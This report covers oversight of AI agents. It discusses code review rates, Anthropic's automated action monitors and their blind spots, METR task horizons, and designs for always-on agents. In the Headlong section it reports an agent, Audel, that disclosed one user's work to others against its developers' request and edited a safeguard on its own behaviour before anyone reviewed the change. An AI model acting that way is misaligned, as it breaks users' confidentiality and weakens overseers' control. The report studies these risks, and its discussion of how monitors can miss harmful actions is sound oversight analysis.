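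Studies of public projects differ on how often people review AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that a person wrote with AI closed without explicit review. When people do review AI-written code, it may take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

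### Machines that check machines

Automated review is now common, but it can leave people with a lot of work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 13% and 23%, depending on the use, had let it generate review comments autonomously. Developers then have to judge the comments, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. The study found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties that AI-driven volume creates.

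Anthropic uses automated checking on a much larger scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck inside the company by mid-2026. In September the company published figures on how it monitors its agents, along with an index of how much of its research Claude leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August.

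An automated monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People review about 50 of the highest-priority cases each week.

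All these figures come from Anthropic. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', who could verify them. Even if the figures are accurate, a block rate of one in 47,000 does not show how well the monitor works, because the agents may rarely attempt anything harmful or the monitor may miss most of the harmful actions they attempt. To find out which, an evaluator would need to know how many harmful actions got through and how many blocked actions were harmless. Planted errors could help test the monitor, as they can with human reviewers.

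This could reasonably be called human oversight. Nobody could read a billion decisions, and a bank's fraud team also looks mainly at payments that software has flagged. People can decide what the monitors look for, read the most serious cases and change the system in response. But they see only what the software selects, so they may never see a kind of error that it does not detect. Bainbridge described the same problem with alarms. It would be worse if the monitors and the agents used similar models, since both might miss the same errors.

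In this arrangement, people therefore oversee the monitors more than the agents, because they are directly involved in almost none of the agents' individual actions. Human oversight would be considerably stronger if people read a random sample of the transcripts that the software did not flag, because they could then find out what it misses.

### Who bears responsibility?

When a system causes harm, people still have to decide who was responsible. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how lay people decide this. They gave each of about 160 people in the UK and US one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In the low-autonomy version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In the medium version, the user asks it only to make money, and the AI chooses hacking. In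 the high version, the AI chooses both the goal and the means after concluding that money would increase its influence. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

| Autonomy of the AI | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Medium | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| High | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants held whichever party had chosen the means, the user or the AI, mainly responsible. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made little difference, as causality ratings in the medium and high versions did not differ significantly. One possible reason is that the goal in this story, making money, is harmless, and the crime lies in the means, hacking. A story with a harmful goal and ordinary means might produce a different pattern.

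Participants judged people and AI systems differently. In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it. Participants rated the person as more causal than the AI, at 83 to 57. An AI that followed the same instructions from a user had received a lower rating than the user.

When the company that developed the AI was included, participants rated the developer as highly causal if it had skipped security tests or ignored their results. This lowered their ratings for the user but hardly affected those for the AI.

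These are lay judgements about fictional cases, and courts may apply different rules. They also don't settle who morally ought to answer for the harm. The experiments did not compare users who had checked the AI's actions with users who had not, so they don't show how people would judge someone who clicked "approve" without reading. The closest case is a version of the story that adds a developer and has the user give the AI an innocent goal, then leave it unsupervised. Participants rated that user as less of a cause of the harm than the user in the original story, which mentioned neither a developer nor a lack of supervision.

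## How long do people let these systems run?

People use "how long an agent runs" to mean three different things. Turn duration is the clock time an agent works between two human inputs. Task horizon is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Service life is how long a system stays deployed, including idle time.

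Suppose a company installs a coding agent in January and removes it a year later. The three lengths might then be as follows:

| Length of time | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turn duration | How long the agent usually works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted | 1 minute |
| Task horizon | How long a person would need for a task that the agent has an even chance of completing | 5 hours |
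| Service life | How long the company keeps the agent in use | 1 year |

Here the task horizon is 300 times the turn duration, and the service life is about 1,750 times the task horizon. The turn duration can also be longer than the task horizon. A simple system that checks every ten minutes whether a website is working might run for a month without human input, although a person could do each check in ten seconds.

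### Turn duration in practice

The most detailed public figures on turn duration come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from Anthropic's public API, through which thousands of customers connect their own software to Claude. The API covers many more kinds of work, but Anthropic sees only separate tool calls there and cannot reliably group them into sessions. In Claude Code it can follow a session from start to finish, so all the duration figures come from that one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

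The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It declined somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the decline was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

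Anthropic acknowledges that turn duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that divides a job among subagents also needs less clock time, so turns can get shorter while people delegate more. More ambitious tasks lengthen turns, and the figures combine all of these changes.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic claimed in late 2025 that Claude could spend more than 30 hours building an app similar to Slack, the workplace messaging service, without a person stepping in. Thirty hours is 2,400 times the median turn. A company can choose a project that suits a long run, whereas the median includes many small requests from customers.

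### How supervision changes with experience

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

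Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this account, but they don't show how closely anyone was watching. Experienced users didn't interrupt about 91% of turns, and they may have watched some of those carefully and ignored others.

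The pattern may have other causes. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some people may be changing a default they never liked. The auto-approval figures also cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been readier than most to trust it from the start.

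Claude also ends many turns itself by asking a question. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. When Claude stopped, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), or clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%). People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

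These questions limit how long the agent works alone, even when its user would have let it continue. Anthropic considers them a useful form of oversight but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### Nearly a million tool calls

To study agents beyond Claude Code, Anthropic had Claude assess a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API. Nearly half came from software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

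Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The burden of approving many steps probably explains part of the difference.

Claude also gave each call two scores from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and a score of 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high one that it is operating independently. This idea of autonomy covers who decides what to do as well as how much people are involved. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores:

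| Group of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building disguised backdoors to steal API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
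| Checking a system's health at regular intervals | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The two scores vary separately, and some of the most autonomous work is routine monitoring. Anthropic uses the scores to compare groups and attaches little meaning to any single score. Some of the riskiest actions may not have been real, because many of the apparent data thefts were probably security tests.

The 73% figure for human involvement is more likely to be too high than too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's ratings, Claude was nearly always right when it rated a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. The figure could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work in software that Anthropic cannot see. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data themselves, so they relied on Claude's ratings and validated them against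 internal data where they could.

The sample also covers a single provider and gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single important email. None of these figures measures how long agents stay in service, because a tool call from an agent that has been monitoring an inbox since last year looks much like one from an agent installed that morning.

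### Later data

A second Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measures delegation by decisions and actions instead of minutes. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

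A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to around ten actions by Claude on average, and sometimes more than 100. Claude tended to take more actions per turn when users let it decide more. It took about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions.

Agents also did more per prompt for people who knew the task well. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Expertise here is specific to the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert when specifying how a script should reconcile accounts. Experts may give instructions that keep an agent usefully occupied for longer. But Claude judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by how precisely people wrote their requests.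 The study also excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, and so left out many of the cases in which nobody is present.

The closest thing to an independent replication is Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software analytics. It used Claude Code records from Jellyfish's own customers, up to late April 2026. The median run lasted one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94. This supports Anthropic's general finding that most runs are very short and a few are very long.

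The two studies' exact numbers are not comparable. Jellyfish rounded durations to whole minutes with a minimum of one, so a 45-second turn would count as a minute. It also did not separate interactive sessions from automated ones, which could make its longest durations higher. Because both studies examine Claude Code, neither shows how people use other companies' agents.

Some of the longest runs involved very little work. In a small sample, Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated builds and tests to finish. Another repeated a check every ten minutes without producing anything. Many of the other long runs also seemed to include waiting for tests, data processing or other companies' systems.

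Jellyfish nevertheless describes long-running agents as more productive. Turns in the longest 0.1% produced about 20 times as many commits (saved code changes) as turns in the shortest 90%. But those long turns lasted at least 94 minutes, compared with a median of about one minute, so they may well have produced less per minute.

### How METR measures a task horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how difficult a task a model can complete. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score the results automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

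1. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's human time, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times.
2. It gives the AI model tools and a harness and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on time and text.
3. Software and people check for runs in which the agent gained a high score by exploiting the scoring, and METR rescores those runs where necessary.
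4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time. If *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

When *t* = *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires the model to be more reliable. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, β would be about 0.69 and the formula would simplify to 16/(16 + *t*), with *t* in hours. The predicted success rate would then be 94% for a one-hour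 task and 33% for a 32-hour task.

An agent may reliably complete some tasks near the length of its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

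### How far to trust the latest values

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model can do and harder ones it cannot, and it was running out of harder ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes an earlier sign of the problem, METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

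In November 2026, METR released a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with evidence on public models' ability to help with AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

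The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%.

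The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days when it was measured on a larger set of tasks. METR attributes this to a slightly different distribution of difficulty in the new tasks.

Equal steps on METR's scale may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

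### Why 16 hours of task is not 16 hours of running

A task horizon measures difficulty in human working time, which can be very different from how long the agent runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that was four times faster would finish a 16-hour task in four hours. But an agent that spends most of the day waiting for tests could run for 16 hours on a job that would take a person one hour of actual work.

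A person leaving an agent unattended also usually wants a better than 50% chance of success. Even when tasks are short, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of tasks. At the 94% success rate calculated above for one-hour tasks, an agent would have about a 38% chance of completing 16 in a row if each succeeded or failed independently. METR would not count those 16 jobs as a single 16-hour task, since 16 people could do them at once. A continuously operating system may have this kind of workload, because its standing goal keeps producing new tasks, and some of its mistakes may affect later work.

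METR's tasks are also simpler than most jobs in several ways. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are too unrealistic to tell us much about AI's practical effects, citing differences that METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and software can score every answer, which leaves less room for value judgements. An agent managing an inbox would have to deal with correspondents and decide which messages matter to its owner.

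The human times also come from people new to the work. METR compares them to a new hire or freelance contractor, who needs longer than someone already familiar with the project. An agent with a 16-hour horizon therefore cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in two working days.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest a large difference between benchmark tasks and everyday work. A November 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Extrapolating from these figures, agents would succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two hours. Success rates also varied greatly by kind of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models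 to users.

Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can currently do in real work. That conclusion is reasonable if people read a horizon as a forecast of performance on the job. It is a weaker objection to METR's own claim, which is that the horizon measures difficulty on a fixed set of tasks. Part of the gap comes from comparing experienced staff with METR's newcomers, which Naam reports could make as much as a tenfold difference.

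### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concluded in February that there was a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It gave two main reasons. The longest turns had lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggested that people were using abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

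Anthropic also cited METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes, but warned that the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR's estimate measures how long tasks take a person, while turn length measures how long the agent runs, and this difference could account for the entire gap. An agent working seven times faster than a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes.

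The steady growth in turn duration is better evidence that something besides new models was involved, such as growing trust or product improvements. In later data from Jellyfish Research, however, the longest turns with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using it, then settled near 90 minutes, within its predecessor's range. New models may therefore prompt people to experiment with longer runs for a while.

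The internal results are the strongest evidence because they connect less intervention with better outcomes. But the models and the product improved over the same months, so people may have intervened less because Claude had become better at the work. If so, the results don't show that any capability had gone unused. Claude also judged which sessions succeeded, and Anthropic's employees know the tool unusually well.

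Agents could probably run unattended for longer than people let them, since many people approve routine actions that the agent would have performed correctly anyway. How much longer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer may let an agent try a fix that works half the time if the tests will expose a failure, but the same success rate would be unacceptable for an agent answering a company's customers overnight. A company could measure this gap by randomly assigning comparable tasks to shorter and longer unattended runs and having people check the results without knowing how long each run was.

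## How does a continuously operating system work?

A continuously operating system may stay in service for months but works for only a small part of that time. According to Anthropic's November 2026 guide for developers, such an agent is "not actually 'always on'", and the phrase only describes what using one is like. The agent sleeps between stretches of work and then uses no tokens, the fragments of text that model companies charge for.

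The guide reports that interest in these agents had revived over the preceding months because models had become better and cheaper. Anthropic, which sells the models, says newer ones are more reliable at understanding what a user wants and knowing when to check in. Costs have fallen most for long jobs. Moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost per solved task by 78% on one benchmark of long coding tasks, while the saving on typical work was 40%.

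### One cycle, from event to sleep

Anthropic calls each stretch of work a run. Suppose a system's standing goal is to keep an inbox in order, and at 3 a.m. a colleague abroad writes to ask whether Thursday's meeting could move.

1. *An event arrives.* The mail service notifies the system's software of the new message.
2. *A session starts.* A session is the transcript of messages and tool calls in which the run takes place. It begins with the event and whatever the system needs to know from earlier runs.
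3. *The agent loop runs.* The model reads the message, looks up the owner's calendar and replies with an offer of Friday at ten.
4. *The run stores its results.* The system records that it offered Friday and is waiting for an answer.
5. *The system goes back to sleep.*

When the colleague accepts on Wednesday, a new run begins. The record from the fourth step gives the model the context it needs to interpret the colleague's message, "Friday is fine."

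A continuously operating system may run several times between two instructions from its owner, sleeping for hours between runs. A month without instructions might therefore include ten minutes of work or several days of it. Turn duration works reasonably well as a measure for coding agents, but it is much less useful for such a system.

### The five parts around the loop

Anthropic's guide names five parts that turn an ordinary agent into an always-on one: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

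In Anthropic's design, a small program called a handler writes each event to the event inbox, a durable list that is usually a database table, and a background program called a worker reads from it. The inbox tracks the status of each event and can discard duplicates. Programmers call this general approach event-driven architecture, because the software responds to events as they come in instead of following a fixed sequence. If every source of events started the agent directly, two messages arriving together could start two competing runs, which might move the same meeting to different days. A crash could also lose a message.

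Duplicate notifications are common enough that designers need to plan for them. Cloudflare warns that outside services may send the same notification more than once. An agent that doesn't check for duplicates would then repeat a visible action, such as replying to a customer.

Timers produce events even when nothing has happened outside the system. Cloudflare's documentation describes an agent that manages a project for weeks or months, looking for overdue tasks at nine every morning and checking progress every half hour. The agent keeps these schedules in a database because a timer held only in memory disappears when the program stops.

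A timer can also start a much simpler system. AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime* describes "routines" in Claude Code, which combine a prompt, a code project and a trigger such as a schedule or an outside event. A routine can, for example, propose updates to a project's components every night. Each trigger starts a full session with a model, which can try another approach when it meets an unexpected error, whereas a conventional scheduled script halts.

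What one run can learn from another depends on memory, and by default it may learn nothing. @IT's *「AIエージェント基盤の構築は色々大変」 Claude Managed Agentsはどう進化しているのか* (2026) explains that in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, each session starts afresh and everything the agent built up is lost when the session ends. Developers can add a memory store, a set of text files that might hold the user's settings, a project's conventions and past mistakes. Another feature, called dreaming, reviews old sessions and stored notes on a schedule, looks for patterns and reorganises the memory. Developers choose whether it updates the notes automatically or waits for a person to confirm the changes.

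A wrong note does more damage than a wrong action. If the system wrongly records that its owner never reads newsletters, every later run that consults the note may delete some, and each deletion would look reasonable to anyone checking it against the notes.

Permissions work much as they do for other agents, except that the owner is often away when the system needs an answer. If the system asks for approval overnight, keeping a program running until the owner replies in the morning would cost too much. Instead, the system saves its state and goes dormant, and the owner's answer wakes it as any other event would. Cloudflare lists human approvals, which can take hours or days, among the things an agent waits for while dormant.

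The system also needs access to its owner's accounts while the owner is away. AI Central reports that Anthropic's service keeps credentials outside the environment where the agent's code runs, and a separate proxy uses them on the agent's behalf. Faulty or malicious code in that environment cannot copy a password, but it could still misuse the access the password gives.

The outbox delivers work to the user. A chatbot user is already looking at the screen when the answer appears, but the owner of a continuously operating system may be asleep or in a meeting. The system or its rules must therefore determine which results justify an immediate message and which can wait for a summary. Keeping outgoing messages in a durable list, as with incoming events, lets the software check after a crash which ones it has already sent.

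### An identity that outlasts its runs

Cloudflare describes a long-running agent as one that "exists continuously but runs intermittently". On its platform, every agent has a small database and a name that serves as its address. After about two minutes without activity, the agent hibernates and uses no computing power. A web request, an email, an alarm or a call from another agent wakes it, and the platform loads its stored data and passes it the event.

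Anything in the database, including schedules, survives hibernation, but values held only in working memory and unfinished requests to other services are lost. An agent can also crash mid-job, so developers have it save checkpoints as it works. If the project manager agent has stored the material it gathered for a report, it can resume from there after a restart. For jobs that last hours or days, Cloudflare recommends that the agent start the job elsewhere, hibernate, and wake when the job finishes.

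Cloudflare, which sells this service, argues for it with some arithmetic. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day, then on average

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

of them are running at once. With a conventional server for each agent, the customer would pay for 10,000. If the agents woke independently of one another, the number running would have a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so it would rarely exceed 130. Agents on similar schedules do not wake independently, however. If all 10,000 followed Cloudflare's own example and looked for overdue tasks at nine o'clock, they would all start together. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the model, which every run incurs.

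In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) argue that an agent's identity, private memory and own versioned software persist while nothing is running. They treat everything else, including the model, harness and server, as a replaceable deployment, so the agent can move to different ones and remain the same agent.

This is a sensible way for engineers to keep track of a system, but it is less helpful to an owner deciding how much to trust it. An agent that has handled an inbox without mistakes since January may have run on a different model until last week. The new model has the notes, but the record mostly reflects the earlier model's performance.

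### Headlong, a loop that needs no events

Laude's *Headlong* (2026) presents an open-source harness from the Laude Institute and MIT, built around an endless loop that prompts a model to choose its next "thought" given its past thoughts. Each thought is text that may include commands for the harness to execute. Messages from people enter the stream of thoughts as observations, and the model chooses whether and when to answer. The loop runs even when no task is open, and there is no checklist unless the agent writes one.

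In Laude's diagram of the Headlong agent's loop, each run ends by scheduling the next. When nobody is talking to the agent, the gap between thoughts doubles from five seconds to ten, then twenty, up to a limit. A new message removes the gap. So although Laude says the agent is never asleep, it also works in separate runs. No outside event is needed to start the next run, and nobody has decided what it will be about.

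This costs $1 to $2 an hour at Laude's settings, or $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month in which nobody says anything to the agent.

Laude's staff spent several weeks with a shared agent named Audel, which they could reach over Slack, Telegram and a mobile app. On its first day, it sent one of them an unrequested audit of eight neglected branches (parallel versions) of that person's code, then corrected its count ten minutes later. It also reviewed two colleagues' unfinished work without being asked and found a model name written directly into the code.

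The most detailed example concerns Audel's memory. On 5 August, Audel built a background process to bring relevant memories into its stream of thoughts. The process worked when Audel called it directly. Late that night, with nobody talking to it, Audel checked whether the process was connected to the rest of its software and found that it was not. The process had searched for new thoughts in the wrong place and returned nothing since it was built. Audel rewrote the code, noticed that its first edit had failed, applied it again and tested the result. The repair took 48 minutes, and Laude later adopted it in the main version of Headlong.

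According to Laude, no one directed the repair or gave permission for it, so it is a good example of a system choosing when to work and what to work on. It is weaker evidence that the idea came from the agent alone, because Laude's staff had noticed early on that the agent's short-term memory was poor, and anything they said to it about this would have entered the stream. They have also adjusted how eagerly it answers messages rather than pursuing its own projects.

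#### What went wrong

All of Audel's conversations feed a single stream, with no separate sessions for different users, so anything one person says is available when the agent answers another. If somebody asks what it has been working on with a colleague, it will often tell them, although Laude has asked it not to. The instructions published with *Headlong* warn users to assume that whatever they tell an agent is shared with everyone else who talks to it.

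The leak results from the same design that lets Audel connect the work of different people. Asking the model to be discreet does not restrict what it can see. Giving each user a separate memory would, but Audel would then lose those connections. Laude has not studied what happens when two people give the agent conflicting instructions.

Audel also stopped its own service by accident three times, and nothing restarted it. The developers added a guard to block the agent from doing this. Two days later, while running tests that nobody had requested, Audel found that the guard also blocked legitimate attempts to stop other agents on the same machine. It changed the guard to protect only Audel's own service and saved the change, which the developers accepted.

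The correction seems to have been right, and the guard never prevented people from stopping the agent. But Audel changed a safeguard on its own behaviour before anyone reviewed the change. It could do this because Laude gives it full access to a dedicated virtual machine. When the necessary software is installed, Headlong normally confines the agent's commands to a container that exposes only the files and credentials its owner supplies.

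An early failure can also shape an agent's later behaviour. Audel tried to hand parts of its work to copies of itself, but a watchdog program stopped any command that produced no output for 30 seconds, and most of the experiments failed. Results from copies reached the main agent 64 times in the first two days and only 12 times in the next twelve days. Laude later changed the watchdog but did not yet know whether the agent would start using copies again.

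These accounts of one agent come from its developers, who mostly chose which episodes to report. Laude acknowledges that it judges changes to the system largely by impression, because standard tests consist of self-contained tasks. Laude also has no measure of whether weeks of self-directed work were worth the money.

### The products of 2026

Commercial systems also run for long periods but usually have less freedom to choose their projects. OpenAI's dots can use more than 4,000 apps. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*, they pursue goals that users set, such as rerunning a scientist's analyses as new data arrives or turning repeated customer complaints into tested changes to a program.

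When a dot has no assigned work, its tools for proactive research are read-only. It is free to choose what to look into because it can do little about what it finds.

This rule works well for preventing unwanted actions, but it does not limit what the dot learns. A dot may read a confidential document during research, keep a note, and use the note later when it has assigned work and more powerful tools. Whether that causes trouble depends on the rules for the later work.

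OpenAI's dots start with built-in rules about when to act independently and when to ask, Engadget reports. Users can add custom rules that sort actions into those a dot may take by itself, those that need approval and those it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). A user might let a dot file messages, require approval before it answers them and block it from deleting any.

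People in Yan's experiment had nearly the same three choices. They mostly picked "ask" and then approved most of the out-of-scope requests they saw. Dots' users may behave differently with real money and correspondence at stake. If they don't, the "never" rules will keep dots within their tasks more reliably than the "ask" rules.

At launch, a dot could not phone its user, and texting was only planned. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced on 28 October that texting was starting to reach Pro subscribers in the United States as a beta. This gives dots a more direct way to interrupt people, since a dot can now text its user unprompted with updates that may be relevant. It can exchange texts only with its user, which closes one route by which a stranger might give it instructions.

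| System | Who decides the goals? | Who checks the work? | How long does it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code routine | A person, in a saved prompt | A person, if the routine ends in a proposal such as a pull request | One session for each trigger |
| Dot with assigned work | The user | The user, for actions that the rules reserve for approval | In the background, with or without the user present |
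| Dot doing proactive research | The dot chooses what to look into | Read-only tools prevent changes; the user can judge what it reports | Between assignments |
| Audel on Headlong | Mostly Audel | Laude's staff, afterwards, through logs and code changes | Several weeks, with short pauses between thoughts |

OpenClaw, an open-source system, connects messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Discord to a coding agent on a computer. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from a research group at Northeastern University, describes persistent agents that have their own workspace, files and memory and keep running even when no one is talking to them. The agents also install tools they need. Laude groups OpenClaw with harnesses that support long tasks and scheduled wake-ups, which suggests its persistence is closer to Anthropic's cycle than to Headlong's unbroken stream. Whoever installs an OpenClaw agent decides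 which computer and accounts it can reach, so two installations may need very different amounts of checking.

Digital Trends groups Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok Bots and Anthropic's Claude Cowork together as part of a move towards always-on work. Readers can't tell much from that shared label about how much each product can do without approval. The two dot rows in the table illustrate this for a single product.

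### Is waking on a timer enough?

In their 1996 paper *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser argued that an agent must sense its environment and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so as to affect what it senses later. They did not count a payroll program as an agent, because it runs once and then waits for somebody to call it again, and its output does not normally affect its later input.

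A timer alone would not make the payroll program a continuously operating system. A company could schedule it for the last Friday of every month, and it would run for years without anyone asking it to, but it would calculate wages exactly as before. The same is true of a routine that only runs a language model on a schedule. The model makes each run more flexible, but a person still sets the schedule, and one run may have no record of another.

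Franklin and Graesser described temporal continuity as being a continuously running process. Read literally, this would exclude Anthropic's and Cloudflare's agents, which stop completely between runs, and would include Headlong only if the pauses between its thoughts did not count. The literal reading is too strict, because engineers stop agents between runs to save money, and an agent that hibernates for an hour would give its owner the same service as one that spends the hour checking an empty inbox.

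The other half of their objection, about later input, is more useful. Memory lets an agent's work on Monday affect what it does on Tuesday. *Agents in the Large* similarly contrasts agents that solve bounded tasks for users with agents that provide lasting assistance while needs and procedures change. But memory isn't enough either, since a payroll program might store each employee's earnings for the year so far and use them to calculate next month's tax.

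Unlike the payroll program, a self-scheduling system can choose when to run next and for what purpose. After offering Friday for the meeting, an inbox system could set a timer to check on Wednesday afternoon whether the colleague had answered. The owner set the standing goal, but the system's own action would cause it to wake for that check.

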